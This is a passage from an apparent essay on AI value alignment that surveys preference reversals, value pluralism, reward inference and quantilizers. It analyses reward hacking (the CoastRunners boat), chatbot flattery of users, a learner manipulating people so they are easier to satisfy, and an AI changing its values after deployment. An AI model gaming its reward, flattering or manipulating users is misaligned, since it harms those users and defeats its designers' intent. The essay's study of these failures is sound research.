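In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott expected the reversals to disappear, or at least shrink a lot, under stronger incentives and stricter controls. They didn't, and many later experiments have found the same pattern. The best evidence on where the contradiction lies comes from Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*

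The researchers gave 184 people two bets and used two methods to estimate how much each person valued each bet. First, they asked for a value directly. Second, they offered repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money, and estimated the sum at which the person would pick the bet half the time.

| Bet | Average payoff | Value from repeated choices | Value stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
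| 25% chance of £50 | £12.50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| 80% chance of £12 | £9.60 | £8.18 | £8.87 |

Loomes and Pogrebna found that 118 people contradicted their own choice between the bets when the comparison used stated values, but only 13 did when it used values from repeated choices. So people's choices mostly agreed with one another, and most of the contradictions were between choices and stated values. The researchers say they are agnostic about what "true" preference is, and they don't conclude that choices reveal it.

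Eighty-five people valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, and still chose the safer bet all eight times. It is difficult to describe a set of values that would make both answers right. The more natural reading is that these people wanted much the same thing throughout and misjudged how much the riskier bet was worth to them. Contradictory values may still be part of the explanation, since people could care about both safety and big prizes, with each question bringing out a different concern.

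Another reading is that they had no settled value for the bets until someone asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a collection of research on this idea, *The Construction of Preference* (2006), which holds that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes easy to notice. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* contrasts this view with the common assumption in social science that people have stable and coherent utility functions. If preferences are constructed, the student with the money pump had two ways of producing an answer that gave different results, rather than two conflicting values for a bet.

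None of these experiments involved chatbots, but chatbot developers also collect judgments in more than one way. People give a thumbs-up to a single answer, much as they put a price on a single bet, but in a comparison they choose between two answers. Their preferences might reverse between these tasks too, and a developer who collects only comparisons would not be able to detect it.

### Two weddings on the same Saturday

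Someone invited to two weddings on the same Saturday can't go to both. Their wishes to attend don't contradict each other, because they could satisfy both if the weddings were on different dates.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that many moral conflicts are worse than this because rescheduling would not help. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he rejected the old belief that all genuine values must fit together. A society that gives people more liberty may have to accept less equality, and a judge who shows mercy may have to give up some justice. Both values are real, so people lose something that matters whichever one they choose. This view is called value pluralism.

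Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Berlin's argument to AI as part of a wider case against fixed specifications of value. He reads Berlin as claiming that correct weights for conflicting values don't exist, not just that nobody has found them yet. If so, telling an AI to be helpful and harmless would not settle how to weigh the two when they conflict, and somebody would still have to decide each case.

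Choices between values can be easy even if pluralism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recommends using "incommensurable" for values with no common unit and "incomparable" for options when no relation such as "better than" holds between them. Friendship and money may have no common unit, but almost everyone can say that betraying a close friend for a dollar is a bad deal.

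*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a harder case. Someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may not prefer either option, yet not consider the two equally good. *Beyond Preferences* calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that real people have such gaps.

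### A small pay rise

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang uses the small-improvement argument to argue that two options, such as a career in accounting and a career in skydiving, aren't simply equal.

1. Neither career is better than the other overall, although each is better in some respects.
2. Add $500 a year to the accountant's salary. The new accounting job is better than the old one.
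3. The new accounting job still isn't better than skydiving.
4. If the old accounting job and skydiving had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other.
5. So they weren't equally good, and neither was better.

A preference model that gives each option a single score can't represent some patterns of choice. Suppose someone picks skydiving half the time against either of two accounting jobs, but always picks the better-paid accounting job over the worse-paid one. Equal scores would fit the first two comparisons but not the third. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts skydiving between the two jobs. It predicts that the better-paid job will beat skydiving 68% of the time, that skydiving will beat the worse-paid job 68% of the time, and that the better-paid job will beat the worse-paid one 82% of the time. All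 three predictions are wrong, and more data with the same pattern won't improve them.

Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks such options are incomparable, and Boot argues that the small-improvement argument supports Raz's view.

Chang's second argument is meant to show that the options are comparable. Mozart and a terrible sculptor are clearly comparable, since Mozart is the better artist. Suppose the sculptor improves in tiny steps until they are as good as Michelangelo. No tiny step seems able to make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on "comparable" being vague. The same reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap after you remove every grain, one at a time.

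A designer can probably ignore the dispute between parity and incomparability, because a single score misrepresents the options either way. It matters more whether the small-improvement argument works, and that argument has an obvious weakness. If you can't tell which of two large jars contains more coins, adding one coin to the left jar won't help you decide, even though each jar contains a definite number. Similarly, someone torn between two careers may just not know which is better.

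### Blurred weights and values that fit together

The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). He suggests that "better than" may be vague in the way "bald" is. If so, there may be no fact about which career is better, and we don't need a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" to explain this.

A simple model shows how vagueness can produce the same pattern. Suppose a career's value is its pay plus w times its excitement. Accounting scores 8 for pay and 1 for excitement, while skydiving scores 2 and 3. Accounting is better if

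8 + w > 2 + 3w,

which means w must be below 3. If our idea of a good career is vague enough to allow any w from 2 to 4, some acceptable weights favour accounting and others favour skydiving. Raising the accountant's pay to 8.5 moves the dividing line only to 3.25, so the small improvement doesn't settle anything. But if the pay rises above 10, accounting is better on every acceptable weight.

Broome also argues that vagueness rules out a zone where definitely neither career is better. Such a zone would presumably have blurred edges. At one edge, it would be definitely false that skydiving is better but not definitely false that accounting is better. Broome thinks this would make accounting better, so the edge couldn't be blurred. Critics have offered counterexamples to the claim that accounting would then be better, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

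Ronald Dworkin rejected Berlin's picture more completely. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he defends the unity of value, the view that our values support one another when we understand them properly. One of his examples is much like the novelist's case. A colleague asks for comments on a bad draft of a book, and the choice seems to be between cruel frankness and dishonesty.

Dworkin thinks a conflict like this should lead us to ask whether it is really cruel to tell a writer something they asked to know and can still fix. If it isn't, kindness never required the false praise, and the conflict came from a crude idea of kindness. He also insists that being unsure of the right answer is different from there being none. Someone who claims there is no right answer needs an argument, just as someone who claims that frankness is right does.

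This is good advice about particular cases, and many supposed conflicts probably do disappear on a closer look. It is harder to accept as a general claim, because we could easily make any two values agree by trimming one whenever they clash, and the person who gives something up may reasonably feel that they have lost more than a bad definition.

### What a split in the ratings means

Raters could disagree for any of these reasons, or because some weren't paying attention. A developer could tell many of these causes apart by keeping better records and asking a few extra questions.

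| Source of the split | What the developer would find |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between people | Each rater gives the same answer again |
| Change over time | A rater's earlier and later answers differ |
| The way of asking | A rater's comparisons and single ratings disagree |
| Slips | A rater's answers vary with no pattern |
| Conflicting values | A rater stays torn after reflection, and a small improvement to one answer doesn't help |

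Slips are common. Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 participants price each of the two bets four times, and only 16 gave each bet the same value every time. Slips can even look systematic. The researchers describe 100 imaginary people whose underlying preferences are consistent but whose individual choices vary at random. If each made three choices, 12 or 13 people would be expected to go in a circle in one direction and only two or three in the other.

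Dropping the inconsistent raters might not help much. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that measures of how rational a person's choices are have low reliability, and replicated this in eight datasets with over 1,600 people, so a developer who removed the least consistent raters this month might remove different people next month.

In Anthropic's data, some raters judged only helpfulness and others only harmlessness. The split between their ratings looks more like a conflict between values, but since no rater applied both standards, we can't tell whether a person who cared about both would have been unable to decide.

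Many apparent conflicts also depend on which answers raters see. Suppose raters score each reply to the novelist as kindness plus w times honesty, where any w from 0.5 to 2 is reasonable.

| Reply | Kindness | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Blunt | 0 | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| Frank but careful | 2 | 4 | 4 to 10 |

Reasonable raters could disagree if they had only the flattering and blunt replies to choose from, and their disagreement would look like a deep conflict between kindness and honesty. The careful reply is better than both under any reasonable weighting of the two values. The live chats about people's own quarrels had a similar problem, because neither AI offered a lot of both support and honesty.

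Most AI failures are poor evidence that human values contradict each other. If values conflict, there should be a range of defensible answers, each of which sacrifices something valuable. The notorious failures fall outside any such range. For example, no reasonable weighting of honesty and kindness would justify telling a user that he is a god. A user who wanted flattery against their own better judgment has a conflict between a craving and a value, rather than between two values. The failures are much better evidence that people's judgments contradict each other, since their ratings clearly change with how much time they have and which alternatives they see.

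Some conflicts between values would remain however well a chatbot was trained. Suppose someone asks for help writing a reference for a friend who badly needs a job. The friend is often late, and the employer specifically asked about punctuality. The writer wants to help the friend and be honest with the employer. A skilful draft can explain why the friend was late and describe everything they do well, but it must either admit the lateness or hide it. Dworkin might say that loyalty to a friend never includes misleading an employer, and the writer might come to agree. If they don't, they can still choose, and most people would probably choose honesty, but they would be giving up something they value.

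## Can true values be recovered from faulty choices?

People make mistakes when they choose, like the student who forgot the chance of losing when pricing a bet. Removing these mistakes might leave only their values. But that requires knowing which choices were mistakes, which is hard to learn by watching people choose.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and economists have long done something similar. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), both fields usually assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from some influences that look random from outside. The assumption can work very well. Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.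 It was safe to assume that drivers don't enjoy traffic jams, but when people choose flattery, we have to ask whether they really value it.

### One choice, four explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

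Suppose the novelist with the weak ending always picks the chatbot that praises the manuscript. At least four pairs fit.

| How the novelist chooses | Value of praise | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever they value most | 1 | 0 |
| Picks whatever they value least | −1 | 0 |
| Picks praise, whatever they value | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 points to whatever feels good at once, then picks the higher total | 0 | 1 |

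The top row describes a rational novelist who loves praise, and the bottom row describes a biased one who loves truth. The middle two rows are absurd, but they predict the novelist's choices just as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour we observed. The second row of the table uses another trick that works for anyone. Reverse the sign of every reward, have the person pursue the worst outcome wherever they used to pursue the best, and the two changes cancel out:

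(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Researchers already knew that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but the older kinds of ambiguity cause fewer problems. Doubling every reward changes no choice, so it does no harm. Others disappear once an observer has watched a rational person in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains even if the observer knows what the novelist would do in every possible situation.

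An AI system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose honesty is worth 1 point to the novelist and flattery −1, or the other way round, and the system has no information about which is true. If it always flatters, it may lose 2 points compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average in either case, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the system does, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward function.

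### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, won't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

A planner and a reward function are enough to compute the behaviour easily, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the behaviour. "The novelist does all this and wants nothing" adds only a few words to a description of what the novelist does. A sensible account has to add much more, including how strongly each bias affects each choice. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours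 the absurd accounts. It also can't separate a sensible account from its exact opposite, because the two differ by only a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts are more complex, but they don't prove it, partly because nobody has a precise definition of "sensible". Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. The point about minus signs depends less on the choice of language, because any ordinary language can express them briefly.

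A commenter called Veedrac objected that the argument is about pairs of mathematical functions, and that we might still be able to use simplicity to distinguish a physical person who skilfully pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly reversed skill. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong (2019) replied that a preference is an interpretation we choose to place on someone, not a fact about the world. That conclusion seems hasty. Computer files don't appear in the laws of physics either, but there is usually a right answer about whether a file is on a disk.

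Looking inside a person's brain could help us work out what she wants, but only if we can interpret what we find there. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker with Bob. Her hand is so strong that she loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and concluded from his confidence that he has them. These goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for either. If we could see that her calculation used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted money. But we would first have to interpret her brain activity to decide which parts of it represented the cards.

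### What more ratings can't separate

We can easily reject the absurd explanations if we assume people generally do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random. It is harder to tell the person who loves praise from the person who loves truth, because either could be sensible about nearly everything else.

Let g be how much more the novelist values the flattering answer than the honest one, and b the extra push that a bias gives the flattering one. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

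chance of picking flattery = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b))).

An ordinary preference model assumes that b is zero. If the novelist picks flattery 73% of the time, g + b must be 1. That fits someone who values praise one point more than honesty (g = 1, b = 0), but it also fits someone who values honesty one point more than praise and has a two-point bias toward flattery (g = −1, b = 2). Collecting more ratings gives a more precise estimate of g + b but doesn't separate g from b.

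Suppose the novelist also chooses on Sundays for the week ahead, and picks flattery only 27% of the time, so the sum on Sundays is −1. If the Sunday choices are unbiased, the novelist prefers honesty but is biased toward flattery on bad nights. If the choices on bad nights are the unbiased ones, the novelist prefers praise, but a wish to look tough biases the Sunday choices. An experiment that lets people change their chatbot's setting would still be worth running, but researchers would have to decide which choices to trust before they could interpret the results.

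### Errors we can check

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but some assumptions about human error have a lot of evidence behind them.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We know that people underestimate how long things take, so we conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that attributed the delay to impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

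"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases from its behavior, using simulated agents that moved around a small grid. Assuming that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks wasn't enough, because the same behavior could come from an agent that has the opposite goals and always picks the worst action for achieving them. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the agent was close to rational or that its goals on some tasks were known. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that did the learning was less accurate than an exact planner, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

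*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) later did much better on the same benchmark, scoring close to the maximum. The method trains a program on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it can infer rewards directly from behaviour without a theory of human error. But the new behaviour has to come from the same source as the training examples, and researchers have to know the true rewards for those examples. They can arrange this by giving people a task. To use the method on flattery, they would need examples from many novelists whose real attitude to praise they already knew.

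Guessing at the biases is also risky. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and another that even tiny errors in the model can lead to enormous errors in the reward. Assuming that people are nearly rational favours the explanation that a person loves praise over the explanation that they love truth, because their choices count as mistakes only if they love truth.

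We can easily establish the student's error by checking the two-week prediction against a calendar. We can check part of the novelist's choice in a similar way. If they think the chatbot praises only good manuscripts, we can show them what it wrote about bad ones. But if they know it praises bad manuscripts too and still want its praise, we have no similar way to check whether their choice is a mistake.

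### Why not just ask?

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) relies on this ability to test a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together from a few movements on a grid. The researchers compared the model's conclusions with those of people who saw the same movements.

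Asking people what they value still requires assumptions about which answers to trust. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong points out that people's statements about their values can be biased or dishonest too. A developer could have people label the unreliable statements, but those labels are also statements and can be unreliable in the same way. Another post, *Normative assumptions: regret*, considers treating regret as a sign that a choice was a mistake. That is often sensible, but a system that simply minimised regret would be a disaster, because a chatbot can easily reduce regret by telling people that they chose well.

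Armstrong also asks why we call it a bias when an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and imagines two variations. In one, the seller privately compliments or insults the customer. In the other, the seller does this while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Most of us wouldn't call it irrational for the customer to pay more after a public compliment, since a reputation is at stake. Armstrong puts the private compliment somewhere between a bias and a good reason.

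Our shared assumptions are therefore weakest when it comes to flattery. Nearly everyone agrees that random numbers shouldn't affect what we want and that it matters how other people treat us. A compliment from a chatbot has something in common with both a random number and the way another person treats us.

A system that can influence people has a further problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a manipulative advert gets people to buy a product, and a naive learner concludes that they really like it. In their model, a system that tries to satisfy the preferences it infers can do better by making the person easier to satisfy. They suggest counting an action as manipulation if it leads people to behave in ways that score badly by their original reward function. But by this test, failing to make someone perfectly rational is also manipulation. The test also requires the original reward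 function, which nobody could find.

### What would you want if you knew everything?

Many philosophers would rely on the novelist's considered judgment rather than the novelist's actual choices and answers. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two examples of how a person's wishes can fail to match what is good for them. A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple has never tried it and has no wish to.

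Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that your good is what a fully informed version of you, free from errors of reasoning, would want you to want in your actual situation. The phrase "in your actual situation" matters because your ideal self's needs can differ from yours. It would have no use for a tutor, since it has nothing left to learn, but it might want you to have one. David Lewis suggested that something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, applies the idea to humanity. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agree.

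The philosopher David Enoch asks why idealised wishes should count for more than actual ones. Changing the battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Similarly, if a person's wishes determine what is good for them, it isn't clear what we would be correcting by improving them.

Sobel replies that information helps people to want an option for what it really is. Someone who wants to know which ice cream they like best should clear their palate between flavours, even if no flavour is best independently of anyone's taste. This reply supports telling the novelist that the chatbot praises almost everything, but it gives much weaker support for removing their craving for praise, since they could understand the praise perfectly and still crave it. *On the limits of idealized values* lists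 removing biases as another possible idealisation. That would bring back the original problem, because somebody would have to decide which of the novelist's tendencies were biases.

### When ideal selves disagree

Sobel had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the full-information approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that a fully informed person has to know what each possible life would be like from the inside, and no one can have all of this knowledge at once. Someone who vividly remembers being famous can't also know how it feels never to have thought about fame.

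If the ideal self experiences the lives one at a time, the order may matter. Suppose one version of the novelist starts with ten years of brutal writing workshops and comes to find praise embarrassing, while another starts with ten years of encouragement and comes to find harsh critics childish. Each then learns everything the other knows, but the attitudes they have already formed shape how they interpret it. Their advice could easily differ, and full information can't settle whose advice to follow, because both versions have it.

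An ideal self might also be too strange to listen to. Someone who has lived thousands of lives may care about one more novel as little as most adults care about a particular sandcastle. Connie Rosati argues that what is good for you must connect with what you care about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. According to *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997), she also thinks the ideal-self account ties people too closely to their present motives. The novelist may hope to become someone who welcomes criticism, even though all their current motives lead them to seek praise. Beaulieu replies that this hope is itself one of the novelist's current motives. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give the hope against the other motives.

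These objections are strongest against the most extreme idealisation. The novelist wouldn't become a different person after learning how the chatbot behaves and taking a week to think. But they may still be undecided, and a designer who keeps adding information until they decide may end up with a different person's answer.

### Does it matter whether values are real?

How to interpret these failures also depends on what one thinks values are. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the correct goal, the goal the designers intended, and the goal they specified. The CoastRunners boat circled because of a gap between the intended goal and the specified one. Philosophers with different views of value can agree about that, but they will disagree about whether there is a correct goal and what it would take to miss it.

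Realists think that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to them. If people still prefer flattery after learning all the facts and thinking for a year, a realist can say that they are all wrong. Their ratings would then reflect a flaw in our access to value, and even unanimous ratings would not guarantee that what people rated highly was good.

Constructivists think values result from applying some procedure, such as careful reflection, to the attitudes people actually have. If reflection would lead the novelist to an answer, the flattering chatbot shows only that nobody had done the reflection. If it would lead to no answer, or to several, the novelist has no settled value for the chatbot to have missed. The failure looks the same in both cases, so a constructivist can't tell them apart without knowing how the reflection would end.

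Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think moral claims are false because they presuppose objective values, and there are none. On this view, we can't learn anything about value from AI failures, but we can still learn a lot about what people want. Someone at OpenAI could be dissatisfied with the boat's behavior without believing in objective values.

### Values that evolution gave us

Realists have to explain how we could know what is good, and evolution makes this harder. Dale and Saad illustrate the problem with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values by favouring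 whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why that would have led them to the truth about right and wrong.

On the most ambitious version of the argument, all our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. If so, alignment has no solution that we could recognise. Instructing an AI system to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because our judgment that it should do so comes from the same source as our other values. Dale and Saad think sweeping arguments like this are the least plausible. More limited arguments challenge particular values, such as our taste for revenge or our preference for our own species.

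Constructivism holds that values depend on our attitudes, so different evolutionary histories would have led to different values. This partly protects our values from being undermined by facts about how they evolved. But suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and would give up the belief on learning how it evolved. Then those facts count against the belief even if constructivism is true.

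A similar argument could apply to flattery, though Dale and Saad don't make it. Perhaps people enjoy approval because, in small groups, it came from allies whose help they needed. Praise from a chatbot doesn't gain them an ally. After thinking about this, some people would want less of that praise, and others would enjoy it as much as before, just as people enjoy sugar-free sweeteners.

Dale and Saad mostly worry that an AI system that behaved well in training could encounter a debunking argument after deployment, accept it, and change its values. Inferring values from human behaviour wouldn't prevent this. They would rather have systems change their values too little than too much, because wrongly accepting an argument could make a safe system dangerous, while rightly accepting one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

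Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. One member might be a utilitarian, another might believe in strict duties, and a third might hold to common sense. An argument that persuades one member will probably fail to persuade another, in which case the parliament doesn't act. Dale and Saad accept that this suits only situations where waiting is safe, which excludes driving on a highway. It also doesn't suit the novelist's case very well, because the parliament has to send some reply even if its members can't agree on what to say about the ending.

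### No true values to miss

All these attempts assume that people have true values to recover. Charlie Steiner rejects this in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about Goodhart's law and value learning. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that people are physical systems, and that finding preferences in a physical system requires choosing a way to model it. Several models may fit equally well and give different answers about what a person prefers. More than one of them can be acceptable, and they aren't competing guesses about a single hidden truth.

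In Steiner's view, we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. The usual view is that a proxy fails when it departs from our true values, so a learner has to match them almost exactly. If Steiner is right, we should worry instead that a system might model people in a way they object to, or settle disagreements between models in a way they dislike. It might also push the world into a state so strange that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

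Steiner concedes that this makes little difference to the standard examples of Goodhart's law. In most of them, people were wrong about what a proxy would lead to, and assuming they had true values works well. On any reasonable model, OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to finish the race. But reasonable models of the novelist differ, and Steiner would say none of them has to be the correct one.

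The argument doesn't quite establish this, since the models may disagree only because some are bad. Giving up the idea of true values also doesn't make hard optimisation safe, because two models of the novelist that agree about every ordinary conversation could still disagree badly about extreme outcomes.

Steiner suggests learning how people want others to interpret them. The novelist might say, "If I ask for praise after a rejection letter, give it to me, but don't assume I want it on Sunday." Many people could give an instruction like this, and it settles which choices to trust, which the ratings couldn't do. But the novelist gives the instruction on a particular day and might give a different one after the next rejection. Steiner accepts that the method is circular. This does little harm if the novelist's instructions mostly agree. If they keep changing, and the novelist stands by each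 of them, it is hard to say what a better method would find.

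## Should value learning aim at something other than preferences?

A novelist might tell a chatbot to offer praise after a rejection letter, but not on Sundays. The novelist is explaining how to treat their preferences, and a system that learns only from which replies people pick never receives that explanation. Most research on value alignment still relies on such picks. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% used principles. Most of the papers (79%) neither defined nor described values, and 87% used utility maximisation, which means training a system to get as much as possible of a single quantity.

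The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers probably raised the figures for preferences and utility. They started from four influential papers on learning from human feedback, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on robots and Atari games. They then collected 576 papers that cited any of the four, ranked them by citation count, and kept 94 that were about value alignment. Papers that cite work on preference learning tend to use preferences themselves, and philosophical work on values that cited none of the four could not have been in the sample.

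The labels are also rough. Two of the co-authors read each paper and agreed 75% of the time about whether it defined values, which is only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was higher, at 0.47, on whether a paper used preferences or principles.

Sampling is less likely to explain why 91% of the papers didn't specify which group of people's values a system should follow, since a paper about preference learning can easily specify whose preferences it means. A separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), aimed to give researchers a shared interpretation of the value alignment problem because they had found it hard to develop one.

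None of this shows that preferences are the wrong target, since the problem could instead be that AI systems pursue that target too confidently or too hard.

### Treating the reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) assumes that a designer has a true reward function in mind and treats the written one only as evidence about it. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, and tests it only on those. The robot later comes across lava, which the engineer never thought about. If it takes the written reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

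Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is, by the true reward, in those situations, and β measures how skilled the designer is. The robot then works backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could have led to it. There was no lava in the tests, so V is the same whether lava is terrible, harmless or wonderful. The robot can therefore work out that the written reward contains no information about lava.

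Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the shortcut takes 4 steps, including one on lava, and the detour takes 8. The robot assigns equal probability to stepping on lava being worth −20, 0 or +20 points.

| Route | Lava is −20 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

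A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, this method kept robots out of the lava much more reliably than taking the written reward literally.

They also tested a version of the CoastRunners problem. Two sensors always agreed about the target during testing, but later only one of them identified some squares as the target. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified. Similarly, a boat that had detected that points and winning always went together in testing might look for a plan that achieved both.

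The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the robot considers. It also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, whereas people who rate flattery highly all err in the same direction.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should avoid excessive caution by asking the designer questions. Asking fits naturally into an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Suppose a chatbot thinks there is a 60% chance that the novelist wants praise. The reply they want scores 1 point, the other scores −1, and asking first subtracts 0.1 because it annoys them. Guessing "praise" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

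That figure assumes the novelist answers correctly. If their answers are right only 60% of the time, asking is worth 0.1, which is less than guessing. The chatbot also needs a theory of when people's answers are mistaken, and it can't get one from behaviour alone. Spizzirri's more basic objection is that assistance games assume people have a utility function to discover. Someone torn between two incommensurable careers may not have one. If they don't, a machine that keeps asking will keep revising its estimate of a function that doesn't exist.

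### Not trying too hard

The other way to keep preferences as the target is to optimize for them less strongly. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while a researcher there. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

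Suppose a person might play CoastRunners in 1,000 equally likely ways. One is to circle in the lagoon, which gets the highest score and does 100 units of harm. The other 999 do no harm.

| Rule | Chance of circling | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Play like a person | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Pick the highest score | Certain | 100 |

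Choosing from the top tenth of actions makes each of them ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the system just copied people. In general, choosing from the top fraction q multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q, as long as harm is never negative. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, which is useful when a designer has forgotten something.

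A quantilizer also avoids a problem with systems that aim only for "good enough", which might meet their target by building a second system that maximises. People rarely do that, so a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour will rarely do it either.

But quantilizers protect only against unusual behaviour, and people often flatter each other. Suppose 30% of human replies to the novelist would be flattering, and the preference model scores all of those above the rest. Every reply in the top tenth is then flattering, so the chatbot flatters every time. This is well within the guarantee, because the harm has risen by a factor of only 3.3.

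They also do badly when they make many decisions in a row, as MIRI acknowledges. If a system picks from the top tenth ten times, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as before. Current coding agents make far more than ten decisions in a session.

Both methods could have helped with the boat without a new theory of value, but they help much less with a chatbot whose users like being flattered.

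### What would a good editor say?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should follow the norms of their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A novelist's editor, for example, is expected to mention a weak ending even if the novelist would rather not hear about it.

Aiming at something other than preferences would change current practice less than it might seem. Developers who collect comparisons usually ask raters something like which reply better follows the instructions or which is less harmful, and rarely ask which one they would personally enjoy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that existing methods already teach models the norms of a role, although researchers describe them as learning preferences. It also accepts that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where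 people are happy to trade cost against quality.

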